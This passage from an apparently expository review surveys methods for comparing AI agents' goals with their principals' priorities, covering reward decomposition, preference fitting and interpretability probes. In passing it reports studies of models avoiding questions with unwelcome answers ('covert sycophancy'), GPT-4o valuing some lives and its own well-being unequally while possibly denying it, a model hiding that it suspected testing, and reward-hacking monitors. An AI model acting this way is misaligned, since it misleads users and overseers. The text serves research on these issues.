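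Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, asked people to judge agents' priorities. They trained simulated drivers with different rewards for speeding up, changing lanes and keeping to the right-hand lane, and Pacman agents that favoured ordinary pills, power pills or blue ghosts. For each pair of rewards, participants (127 for the drivers and 159 for Pacman) judged which one the agent put first, or whether it was indifferent. Half the groups saw reward bars. Some groups saw typical moments, while others saw moments where the choice of action made the most difference.

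In both environments, reward bars made people's answers significantly more accurate, but close priorities were still hard to tell apart. One driver earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. With reward bars, 55 per cent of answers about that pair were right when people saw the most important moments, and 44 per cent when they saw typical moments. Without bars, 26 per cent or less were right. Guessing among the three answers would give 33 per cent.

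Two features of the design make these results harder to interpret. The agents learned with the Hybrid Reward Architecture, so their bars may have had the flaw that Juozapaitis and colleagues found. Also, the size of a reward in Pacman does not determine what an agent will prioritise, because ordinary pills earn little but are everywhere, so the researchers decided the right answers by watching the agents play and looking at their values for each part. The bars displayed those same values, which gave people who saw them an advantage.

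Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, used similar simulated drivers to test a different display, COViz, which plays a video of what the agent did alongside what would have happened if it had taken its second-best action. In a study of 115 people, participants correctly answered an average of 45 per cent of questions about the drivers' priorities with reward bars, 42 per cent with COViz, 64 per cent with both and 31 per cent with neither. A second study, in which 49 people tried all three kinds of explanation, gave nearly the same results. The combination helped most with a driver whose rewards favoured both changing lanes and being in the right-hand lane, which often require the same move. Yet 26 of the 49 people ranked the combination last, and people's confidence in their answers did not differ significantly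 between the displays.

Participants in the last two studies only had to rank priorities. A ranking would not distinguish Robot 2 from the principal, because both put distance first and rank time and battery equally. None of the studies asked people to estimate how much more one part mattered than another, or to compare an agent's priorities with a principal's.

### Hierarchies written into the program

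Programmers can also write a goal hierarchy directly into an agent, as they do with belief-desire-intention agents, which choose among ready-made plans according to their beliefs and preferences. The plans form a goal-plan tree, with actions at the bottom and goals above them. Some goals require all the steps below them, while others require only one of several alternatives, and each alternative may have conditions.

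Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, uses an agent that wants coffee. It can get poor free coffee from the kitchen if it has a staff card, either its own or a colleague's. If a colleague called Ann is in her office, it can get decent free coffee there. If it has money, it can buy good coffee from a shop. Suppose it fetches its own card, goes to the kitchen and makes coffee. Asked why it fetched the card, a program that reads the tree gives six reasons:

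- The agent wanted kitchen coffee.
- It had its own card.
- A staff card was available.
- Ann was not in her office.
- It prefers using its own card to borrowing one.
- It prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

Asking why the agent fetched its own card instead of a colleague's leaves only two reasons: it had its own card, and it prefers using that one.

Unlike a chart of reward parts, this explanation keeps the agent's beliefs separate from its preferences and shows what each action was for. A principal could go through the same tree and mark where they disagree. Someone happy to pay for better coffee would reverse the last preference and keep the rest. But the basic tree does not record how much the agent prefers one option to another. Somebody also has to write the tree, because an agent that learns its behaviour from reward does not come with one.

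Winikoff also tested such explanations on 104 people, using a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. Participants trusted the systems more after short explanations that addressed a specific comparison than after full ones. In two of the six scenarios, people who read a full explanation were less confident that the system had done the right thing than people who read none. The study measured trust, confidence and how well people felt they understood, but it did not test whether the explanations gave them a more accurate idea of the system's goals.

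### What named parts can hide

The names of reward parts are for human readers, and the agent doesn't use them. If an engineer accidentally swapped the labels for time and distance, Robot 1 would still take route A, but its chart would show +6 for distance and −3 for time. A reader would wrongly conclude that it chose A to stay away from people. A vague label, such as "distance kept from people", can also mislead.

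The designer also decides where to divide the reward, and van Seijen and colleagues point out that any reward function can be split in infinitely many ways. Suppose Robot 1's designer had divided time saved into time at pick-up, on the road and at the door, each contributing +2 to the choice of A over B. No single part would then outweigh the 3 points lost on distance, and a sufficient explanation would need two reasons instead of one. The robot's behaviour would be identical. (Splitting a goal can also change how much weight people give it.)

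Defenders can reply that every reward function contains such decisions, and that decomposition at least lets other people question them. Septon and colleagues suggest asking users for the parts, so that the divisions match how users think about the task. *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions* (2019) presents a method for learning the parts automatically, by looking for rewards that an agent can pursue one at a time without collecting the others. The designer then doesn't have to choose the parts, but someone still has to interpret and name each one.

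A chart shows ends more clearly than means because it has a bar for everything that earns reward and none for things that are useful only because of what they lead to. If a stop at a charging point is worth 8.1 points because a delivery follows, all 8.1 appear under deliveries. The tank's health was missing from the bars for a similar reason.

The bars are also learned estimates, which can be wrong. In the tank study, the bars showed large expected penalties for damaging friendly forts even when the agent was about to attack an enemy. The agent had learned these estimates while still making random moves, some of which hit its own side, and the estimates still included penalties for such accidents after the random moves had stopped. All eight participants who noticed the problem had seen reward bars.

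Other estimates are harder to judge. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-level Robotic Explanations*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up cubes in a set order of colours, with one reward part for colour and one for shape. In one scene, the network's values for a blue cube were 0.557 for colour and 0.516 for shape, and its values for a red cube were 0.017 and 0.745. Both objects are cubes, so the difference in shape value must come from either the network's predictions of what would happen later or an error, but the chart does not show which.

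The defenders have a strong answer here, because the designer knows the weights and an analyst can divide them out. The robot with the faulty map has the principal's weights but takes C instead of B. Its chart shows +3 for distance in favour of C. Dividing by the weight of 3 shows that the robot expects C to keep it one point further from people than B would. The true map shows the opposite, so the fault is in the robot's beliefs. An analyst using inverse reinforcement learning would need separate evidence of what the robot believed to reach the same conclusion. Some errors are even easier to spot. In Lunar Lander, Juozapaitis and colleagues noticed large positive values for a penalty that could only be negative, and traced them to the optimisation algorithm.

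Septon and colleagues add that reward bars are part of how the agent makes its decision, whereas saliency maps come from an analysis done afterwards and may misrepresent that decision. This is a real advantage, but only for agents that choose by adding up values. A language model trained with human feedback draws each word from learned probabilities. Its developers could split the training reward into named parts, but the finished model would not add up those parts when generating text.

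An aim the designer did not list has no bar in the chart. In an agent that chooses actions by adding up the estimated reward for each part, such an aim can affect behaviour only by distorting the estimates for the listed parts. If the agent that kept collecting useless keys had worked this way, its chart would have shown each spare key as leading to future reward from opening boxes. An analyst could catch this error by comparing each part's forecast with the reward that followed. But boxes outnumbered keys during training and nearly every key did open a box, so the forecasts would have looked accurate until the agent met a level with more keys than boxes.

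## The case for offering choices and fitting a ranking

Economists offer people choices and infer from the answers how much each option is worth to each person, since no one can rebuild a person with separate, named motives. The same method suits language models, which will answer thousands of questions about their preferences but do not choose words by adding up named rewards. The analyst also decides which choices to offer, and so could ask the delivery robots about route D on the first day instead of waiting for the town to open it.

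Offering choices also makes it easier to compare models with people, because a model and its principal can choose between the same two outcomes, described in the same plain English. The rewards that *The Alignment Auditor* inferred instead put weights on one model's internal numbers, which have no meaning outside that model.

### From choices to scores

The Bradley–Terry model gives every option *x* a score s(x). The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

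P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(x) − s(y)))).

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 2 gives 0.88. The analyst works backwards from the observed choices to the scores that make them most probable. Suppose a robot picks route B over C in 73 trials out of 100, and C over A in 73 out of another 100. B must then score 1 more than C, and C 1 more than A, which matches the gaps between Robot 2's scores of 8, 7 and 6. The analyst can't recover the scores themselves from choices, because adding the same number to all of them doesn't change the probabilities.

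The fitted scores also predict that the robot will pick B over A about 88 times in 100. If it picks B only 60 times, no single set of scores fits all three results.

Thurstone's model, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, treats noise differently. An option's worth to the chooser varies from one occasion to the next along a bell curve, with an average μ and a variance σ². The chooser picks whichever option is worth more at that moment, so

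P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ gives the area under the standard bell curve up to that point. If the averages are 1 apart and the variances add up to 1, the probability is 0.84. If the variances add up to 4, it is only 0.69. This model can therefore record that someone has a steady opinion of one outcome and an erratic opinion of another, which Bradley–Terry scores cannot.

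Asking the same question many times is one way to estimate these probabilities. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, instead read them from the probabilities a network assigns to each possible answer. They point out that these probabilities count as stable preferences only if they meet certain conditions that the network's design does not guarantee, such as staying the same when an option is relabeled.

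Both fitting methods return scores even for a chooser with no consistent ranking. A simple check for consistency is to count cycles. Three options make three pairs, which can be answered in eight ways. Two of the eight are cycles, such as B over C, C over A and A over B, so someone who answers by tossing a coin produces a cycle 25 per cent of the time. But a noisy chooser with a consistent ranking also produces some cycles. Robot 2, choosing once between each pair of routes under the Bradley–Terry formula, would produce one about 13 per cent of the time.

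*Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, a 2026 study, reports that when eight models chose between films, cycles turned up in 3.8 to 12.7 per cent of cases. The Bradley–Terry formula predicted 16.1 to 19.9 per cent, so the models were more consistent than the formula assumes. A low rate shows that a model's choices follow some order, but the order may have nothing to do with goals. For example, a model that always picked the film whose title came first alphabetically would never produce a cycle.

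### Five hundred outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, applied this approach on a large scale. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and asked 23 language models which of two they would prefer. They usually asked each question ten times, and they presented the options in both orders because some models with no clear preference answer "A" whatever it stands for. The 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, so a program chose which pairs to ask about, favouring those whose outcomes had similar scores or had come up rarely. The researchers then fitted Thurstone's model to the answers.

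The larger models had more coherent preferences. Cycles fell below 1 per cent in the largest, and the fitted utilities became better at predicting choices left out of the fitting. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure on seven newer models and predicted 94 per cent of such choices correctly. But a single ranking may not be the best description, since *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports a better fit from mixing several.

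Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether the sizes of the gaps between utilities were meaningful, by asking models about gambles such as an even chance of 100 dollars or nothing. In larger models, the utility of a gamble came closer to the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. This held even when the models had to supply the probabilities themselves, for example when comparing a party's victory in an election with victories by its individual candidates. The utilities also partly predicted free-form answers. When asked questions such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

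### Exchange rates between lives

Utilities make it possible to calculate how much of one thing a model would give up for another. For each good, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve

U(N) = a · ln(N) + b,

where N is the quantity and *a* and *b* are numbers specific to that good. Setting two curves equal gives an exchange rate. By this calculation, OpenAI's GPT-4o valued one life in Japan as much as roughly ten in the United States, and one atheist's life as much as roughly ten Christians' lives. It also valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. The model may deny such preferences if someone asks about them directly.

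A comparison of goals is meant to find trade-offs like these, which few principals would endorse. But the ratios also depend on how strongly the model responds to numbers. If two goods have the same *a*, the exchange rate is exp((b₁ − b₂) / a), so a difference of 1.15 between their values of *b* gives a rate of 10 to 1 when *a* is 0.5, but 100 to 1 when *a* is 0.25. A model that hardly responds to numbers will therefore appear to make enormous trade-offs between groups it barely distinguishes. A rate of ten to one may reflect indifference to how many people die as much as a preference for one nationality.

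### Traces inside the network, and a simulated assembly

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the rankings could be detected in the models' internal states. They gave a model one outcome at a time, recorded its internal state, and trained a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum, to predict the outcome's utility from that state. In larger models, the probe predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. The internal state therefore contains information about an outcome's rank even when the model sees no alternative. The test does not establish that the model uses this information when it chooses.

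They also tried to change a model's utilities to match the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly. In a real assembly, a representative sample of the public deliberates on a contested question. Here, a large Llama model played six citizens for each question, with ages, jobs and incomes from US census records and a randomly assigned political party. The researchers then trained a smaller Llama model, with eight billion parameters, to reproduce the split of votes. It agreed with the assembly's majority on 73.2 per cent of test questions before training and 90.6 per cent afterwards.

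This is a complete cycle of measuring two rankings, finding the gap and reducing it, and it shows that ordinary training can move a model's choices a long way towards a target. But the test questions drew on the same 373 outcomes as the training questions, and the principal was the American public as represented by a larger language model. If that model represents people's preferences wrongly, training copies the errors and the agreement score still rises.

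### Making models do what they choose

The models in *Utility Engineering* only stated their preferences. Economists distrust such statements from people, who often state one preference and act on another. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, therefore had 20 models choose between two tasks and then carry out the one they chose. They fitted Bradley–Terry scores with an extra term for each model's tendency to favour the option in the first or second position.

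One experiment let models choose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. Some tasks were tedious, such as sorting words or converting temperatures, and others were creative, such as writing crossword clues or metaphors. For the same length of output, most models chose the short version more often when the task was tedious, and the difference was larger in more capable models. This could plausibly be a real divergence, because developers train models to be useful assistants and much of the work people want to hand over is tedious.

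In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. Most of the questions came from Quora. The researchers also looked at what models write when they are free to write anything, and added 20 "leisure" questions that would prompt such writing. Nearly every model liked these best. Their polish may partly explain this, because a language model helped write them and the models preferred well-written questions in general.

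All 20 models avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. The effect was 310 points on the Elo scale used in chess, so the models would choose an otherwise similar question without an unwelcome answer about 86 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy. It would be hard to notice in an agent that decides which of its user's requests to deal with first, because every answer the agent gave could be honest while it kept putting off the requests that called for bad news.

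The third experiment used samples of professional work from nine sectors of the economy. Models tended to prefer scientific and technical work and to avoid real estate. The typical correlation between two models' rankings was 0.5 to 0.6 for sectors, compared with 0.79 for types of question. The simulated assembly used one model as a stand-in for the principal. Even the lower correlation is a reason against doing this, because a preference that both models share will not show up as a difference between them.

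More capable models again produced fewer cycles when choosing between questions. For the work tasks, the evidence for this trend largely disappeared once the researchers excluded models with a strong tendency to choose options by their position.

Carrying out the task makes these choices more informative than a bare statement of preference, but nobody knows what, if anything, a model loses by picking the longer list, whereas a person loses an hour. Wang and colleagues measured effort by the amount of text a model produced, and they stopped the professional tasks after 300 tokens without telling the models in advance. They tested 20 agents but no human participants, so the study has no data on principals. Such preferences also may not carry over to new settings. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) found in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language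 Models* that standard preference tests did not consistently predict how language models played games with conflicting motives, although behavioural models fitted to one game kept some predictive value in others.

### Weights for models and for people

Other researchers have compared models' weights with people's. The Moral Machine, an online experiment, collected 40 million human decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, gave similar dilemmas to 75 versions of language models. The dilemmas varied nine factors, including age, number of people and whether they were crossing legally. For each factor, Takemoto calculated how much a change, such as from old to young, altered the average probability of being spared. This gave nine numbers for each model and nine for the human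 respondents.

Larger models were closer to the human numbers, but a model ten times larger was only about 21 per cent closer. The human numbers are averages over people who disagree, so a model could match them perfectly and still differ sharply from the person it works for.

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, borrowed a formula that psychologists had already fitted to people. It describes how someone decides what to say about, for example, a friend's terrible cake. The total value of a remark *u* is

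U(u) = ω₁ · U_inform(u) + ω₂ · U_kind(u) + ω₃ · U_image(u).

The first part measures how well a listener could work out the speaker's true opinion, and the second measures how good the inferred opinion would make the listener feel. The third measures how well the remark conveys the balance between honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to show. That balance, φ, runs from 0 for pure kindness to 1 for pure information. The speaker chooses among remarks by the softmax rule.

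Models read stories in which a speaker privately gave a cake or a poem between one and five stars, and then picked one of eight remarks, such as "not amazing". The researchers calculated the weights that best explained the picks. People whose goal was to be informative had a φ of 0.49, and people whose goal was to be kind had a φ of 0.37. The same instructions moved the models in the same directions but much further. A principal who tells a model to be kind may therefore get more flattery than a person would offer.

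The method can also track how weights change during training. Murthy and colleagues trained two open models on two sets of feedback with two algorithms, and found that most of the change came in the first quarter of training. The starting model seemed to matter more than the feedback or the algorithm.

Weights from such a formula are easy to interpret because each part has a definite meaning. But psychologists designed the parts to explain people. If a model has some other aim, such as avoiding criticism, the fitting will spread that aim's influence over the three parts. Murthy and colleagues acknowledge that these may not be the goals that best describe language models. The stories given to human participants also showed the speaker's opinion on a different scale, from zero to three hearts, so small differences between human and model weights mean little.

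### Separating costs from beliefs

A doctor's decision depends on how likely a disease is and how bad each kind of mistake would be. As with the robot's faulty map, the decision alone does not separate the two. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) therefore asked models about each separately. Their study also comes closest to directly comparing an agent's priorities with a principal's, because it expresses both in the same units.

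They described patients to OpenAI's GPT-5 (at high and minimal reasoning settings), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout, all from 2025. The cases concerned heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in infants. In one conversation, the model gave the probability that the patient had the condition. In another, it decided whether to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

The researchers assumed penalties for a false alarm, a missed case and deferring. Suppose these are 1, 4 and 0.5. If the probability of disease is *p*, the expected penalty is (1 − *p*) × 1 for diagnosing it, *p* × 4 for ruling it out and 0.5 for deferring.

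| Probability of disease | Diagnose | Rule out | Defer | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | Rule out |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.5 | Defer |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 0.5 | Diagnose |

A model that diagnoses the disease may have these costs and assign a probability of 0.6 to the patient being ill. Or it may assign a cost of 4 to both a false alarm and a missed case, and a probability of 0.9 to the patient being ill. Its stated probability helps distinguish the two explanations.

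To allow for inconsistency, Yamin and colleagues made the probability of each decision proportional to

exp(−expected cost / β),

where a larger β means more erratic choices. They then found the costs that best explained a model's decisions. Only the ratios between costs can be recovered in this way. If every cost doubles and β doubles too, all the probabilities stay the same. A model that regards every mistake as grave but chooses erratically thus looks identical to one that regards mistakes as minor and chooses steadily. For comparing priorities this is a small loss, because the ratios are enough to determine the cheapest decision in every case. In the example they are 4 for a missed case and 0.5 for deferring, each relative to a false alarm.

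The models also stated what they thought the costs should be. Yamin and colleagues measured how often a model's decision had the lowest cost, first using the costs it stated and then using the costs inferred from its decisions. They repeated the second test after adding the model's own probability estimate to the question.

| Model | Self-reported costs | Revealed costs | Revealed costs, with own probability in the question |
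|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 High | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5 Minimal | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |

Self-reports were clearly the worse guide, often because they exaggerated the cost of a missed case. But the gap probably overstates how badly the models describe themselves. The researchers fitted the revealed costs to the same decisions they used for scoring, which gave those costs an advantage. In some settings the models also deferred almost every time, which a single high cost for mistakes is enough to explain. The question also asked what the costs *should* be in a system to support diagnosis, and a model could answer sincerely and correctly without describing its own decisions.

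A model's stated probability may not be the belief behind its decision. Adding random errors that shifted the probabilities by about 10 per cent on average typically changed the revealed ratios by no more than 2.5 per cent. Averaging five answers instead of using one made less than 2 per cent difference. These checks show that small random errors have little effect, but a model whose stated probabilities differed systematically from the beliefs it acted on could pass both.

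### Giving a model someone else's costs

Yamin and colleagues next stated a set of costs in the question, as a principal might, and estimated the models' costs again from their new decisions. The estimated cost ratios usually moved towards the stated ones but often did not match them. GPT-5 High was the most likely to land near the target, while GPT-5 Minimal tended to stop short and Llama to overshoot. Ratios moved the wrong way in 12.5 per cent of settings for GPT-5 High and 25 per cent for GPT-5 Minimal, and did so most often for DeepSeek-R1.

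If revealed costs describe something real about a model, they should predict how much its decisions will improve when it is given the principal's costs. The researchers simulated an ideal decision-maker with the model's stated beliefs, replaced its revealed costs with the principal's, and calculated how much the total cost of its decisions would fall, as measured by the principal's standards. The predicted fall had a correlation of 0.56 with the actual fall when the model was given the new costs, so measured divergence was a useful but rough predictor of how much a principal would gain by stating their priorities.

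The correlation rose to 0.91 when the simulation used the costs the model adopted in practice instead of the ones supplied. This suggests that most of the error in the forecast came from models adopting the instructions imperfectly. The researchers could estimate the adopted costs only after seeing the new decisions, so the 0.91 result is not a forecast.

The same reasoning failed when they corrected beliefs instead. They gave the models accurate probabilities and predicted the benefit assuming the models' costs would stay the same. The correlation between predicted and actual benefit was −0.26, so larger predicted gains tended, if anything, to go with smaller actual ones. When they re-estimated the costs from the new decisions, the correlation rose to 0.75. Seeing a probability had changed the models' apparent priorities as well as their information, and the models now acted as if deferring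 were more costly.

This makes it harder to say which costs are the model's own. GPT-5 High has one set of ratios when it reads only a patient's details and another when the question also includes a probability, even if that probability is its own earlier estimate. Yamin and colleagues did not try this, but doctors could answer the same questions about the same patients, and an analyst could fit their costs the same way. How far the doctors and the model diverged might then depend on whether the question included a probability.

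## The case for reading goals from inside the network

Supporters of this approach point out that the computation behind an agent's past behaviour would also run in untested situations, so an analyst who understood it could predict what the agent would do there. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives two more reasons not to rely on behaviour alone. An agent may fail at a task because it lacks the ability, even if it has the right goal. It may also behave well while it has the wrong goal, for as long as good behaviour serves that goal.

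A model's written reasoning may not fully reveal its goals. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that a team at the AI company Anthropic that studies the inner workings of networks worries that models now do more of their thinking without writing it down. The team found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

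### Probes and interventions

A neural network turns an input into an output through many layers of arithmetic. Researchers call the intermediate results activations, and they can record all of them. A probe is a simple classifier that they train to predict some fact from the activations. A linear probe gives each possible answer *k* the score

w_k · g,

where g lists the activations and w_k lists the probe's weights for that answer. The answer with the highest score wins. Suppose a probe reads two activations from a delivery robot, (0.5, 2), and has weights of (1, −1) for "will turn right" and (−1, 1) for "will turn left". The scores are −1.5 and 1.5, so the probe predicts a left turn.

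As with the probe that predicted language models' utilities, accuracy shows that the information is present in the network, but not that the network uses it. For example, a robot that avoids crowds may also detect noise, since crowded streets are loud. A probe for crowds might use the activations for noise and usually be right, even if noise had no effect on the robot's route.

Researchers therefore also intervene, changing activations while the network runs and checking whether its behaviour changes as expected. Adding the weights for "right" to the robot's activations gives (1.5, 1), and the scores become 0.5 and −0.5. If the robot now turns right, the activations that the probe reads affect its steering. If it still turns left, either those activations have no effect or the network also stores the same information elsewhere.

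### Plans inside a Sokoban player

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one bad push can make a level impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game from reward, with no built-in model of the rules or procedure for looking ahead. Each of the network's three layers keeps 32 numbers for every square of the grid.

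The researchers trained linear probes to predict two things from a square's 32 numbers: the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Either prediction could also be "never". These probes did far better than probes given only the board. Drawn as arrows, their predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers held the agent still for five steps at the start, the arrows predicted its later moves better, as expected if the network was using the time to improve a plan.

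To test whether these plans caused the agent's moves, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. They added the probe's weights for "never" to squares on the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The agent then took the long route in 90 to 99 per cent of levels, depending on the layer. Random changes of similar size had the same result in about 30 per cent, so disruption alone explains some of the effect but not most of it. Making the agent push a box the long way worked less often, in 56, 73 and 81 per cent of levels in the three layers.

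In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) read the plan of another network of the same design without using probes. The network has 96 channels, each a grid of numbers matching the board. In many of them, a high number on a square means the agent will move, or push a box, in one particular direction from there. The researchers classed 59 channels as carrying the plan. Erasing what those channels had stored from earlier steps cut the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37.

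Editing the channels for box movements changed the agent's action 86 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent when using a probe. For the agent's own movements, the figures were 53 per cent for the channels and 21 per cent for the probe. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that probes also put weight on channels that merely correlate with the plan.

### A preference that is not stored anywhere

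The study also describes how the network plans. It first marks a few squares beside each box and target. With each round of calculation, the marks spread by about a square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and they continue straight more readily than they turn. Walls produce negative numbers, which travel back along a blocked path and erase it so another can grow. When two paths for the same box compete, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains.

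Taufeeque and colleagues found no lower numbers for longer paths in the network's plan, even though training took away 0.1 points for every step. The network still usually chooses short paths because the marks from the box and the target meet sooner along them.

They tested this explanation on a level with a route of 7 steps and another of 13. They set the network's starting activations so that each route was already drawn except for its last two squares. The network completed both and kept the longer one. When they left three squares missing from the long route and two from the short one, it kept the short one. They tested only one level, and the network would probably never reach such a starting state by itself. But studying the mechanism led them to a prediction about unfamiliar conditions that they would not have reached from logs of ordinary games.

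This makes it hard to compare the network's goals with the principal's. The principal's list contains a penalty of 0.1 per step, but an analyst would find no quantity in the network's plan from which such a penalty could be subtracted. Inverse reinforcement learning would probably infer a step penalty from the network's ordinary games. That penalty would predict most of the network's choices but misdescribe how it makes them. A probe for path length might succeed too, because the network also forecasts its future reward, and Taufeeque and colleagues think it does so by counting the marked squares. However, the network does not use that count to choose its path.

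The researchers did find the preference in the network, but they extracted it as an account of a process, which took a close study of one small network. Four more networks that they trained separately had the same kinds of channels and largely the same mechanism. The researchers still could not explain when the agent switches from one box to another, or why moving the agent by a single square sometimes changes its plan.

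### Wrong maps and useless keys

Arghal and colleagues combined behavioural and internal tests on OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B. The model was given the whole of a grid as text and moved one step at a time towards a goal square. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares. The model made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference.

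When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key. On a grid with two equally short routes, one of which passed a useless key, it collected the key 67 per cent of the time. This resembles the agent that kept gathering spare keys. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned to associate keys with progress in games, but their tests of the model's internals used grids without keys, so the clearest hint of an unintended goal remains unexplained.

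Those tests tried to recover the model's picture of the grid. A linear probe identified 39 per cent of squares correctly on 11 by 11 grids, and a small neural network identified 76 per cent, both from activations recorded just before the model began to reason. The maps were imprecise, placing the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average and missing many walls.

A recovered map can help tell a false belief from a different goal, as it would for the delivery robot with the faulty map. Arghal and colleagues worked out the best moves on each recovered map. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the recovered one, which suggests that many of the model's mistakes came from what it believed about the grid. Some of these matches must be luck, since there are only four possible moves. Over all moves, the real grid also predicted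 the model's choices slightly better than the recovered maps did.

The results depend on whether the analyst looks before or after the model reasons. After the model had reasoned, the maps' accuracy fell from 75 to 60 per cent, while that of a separate probe for the next move rose from 42 to 66 per cent.

The interventions were less successful than in Sokoban. The researchers copied in activations from a run where the agent or the goal was in a different place, and the model's choice of move changed only when they did this in every layer at once. Changing a single layer, in the part of the text where the map probes had worked, had no effect. The model may spread the information over many layers, or the probes may have read a copy that the model doesn't use.

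### Pain, pleasure and points

Comparing goals requires knowing how much one thing counts against another. Bianco and Shiller (2026) looked for such a trade-off inside Google's Gemma-2-9B-it in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*. The model had to choose 1, 2 or 3 and would receive that many points. Some prompts added that choosing 3 would bring pain of a stated intensity, and others that choosing 2 would bring pleasure. In a preliminary test, the model almost never chose 3 when doing so would bring pain, and it often gave up a point for pleasure.

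Linear probes separated the pain prompts from the pleasure prompts perfectly, starting in the first two layers. The prompts contain the words "pain" and "pleasure", which makes this result less impressive. A classifier that only counted words and word pairs scored 0.74, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Other probes recovered the stated intensity quite well, but Bianco and Shiller fitted and scored them on the same prompts.

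For the interventions, they subtracted the average activations for pain from those for pleasure, scaled the difference to length 1, and added multiples of it to the model's activations. Before any change, the model's average score for 2 was 1.25 higher than its score for 3, so it would pick 2 about 78 per cent of the time if those were the only options. Adding 200 times the scaled difference at layer 15 raised this to about 90 per cent, and subtracting the same amount lowered it to about 42 per cent. Multiples of up to 2 had almost no effect, and at layer 13 the large changes had the opposite effect.

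The opposite test removed the pain–pleasure component at layer 15, and the gap between the scores fell only from 1.25 to 1.125. The model therefore hardly depends on that component at that layer, although a probe can read it there without error. The 200-fold results are also weak evidence about how the model normally decides, because very large changes can put a network in a state that no ordinary input would produce. Bianco and Shiller examined only the first 16 of the model's 42 layers, and later ones might matter more.

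### Translating activity into text

Researchers have found it hard to explain large models as fully as the Sokoban network. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's team used to aim to break networks down into understandable parts and explain how they interact, but now gives priority to work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Cammarata is more optimistic, and argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers can now understand most individual neurons even in very large models, and that early networks looked tangled mostly because of fixable design flaws and weak tools. Cammarata works at Goodfire, a company that sells tools for understanding networks, and calls the argument a working hypothesis. Even if it is right, finding a goal could still be hard,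 because the Sokoban network's channels were mostly readable and none of them held its preference for short paths.

A more modest approach is to translate activations into ordinary language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains two copies of the model being studied. One learns to describe an activation in words, and the other learns to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation closely matches the original. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so, and the researchers confirmed these findings by other methods.

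A principal can read such a description, just as they can read a reward written as a program. But the training does not directly reward descriptions for being true, so a description could help to rebuild the activation and still mislead a human reader. Lindsey regards translation as the more tractable approach, and Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on it, but the team does not consider it reliable enough to be a main line of defence. A related tool reads out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved it partly by filtering out spurious words.

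Monitoring also requires less of these tools than comparing goals does. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, and probes that detect it. A signal that only accompanies bad conduct is enough to raise an alarm, but it doesn't show what the agent was after or how much it would give up to get it.

### The principal's side

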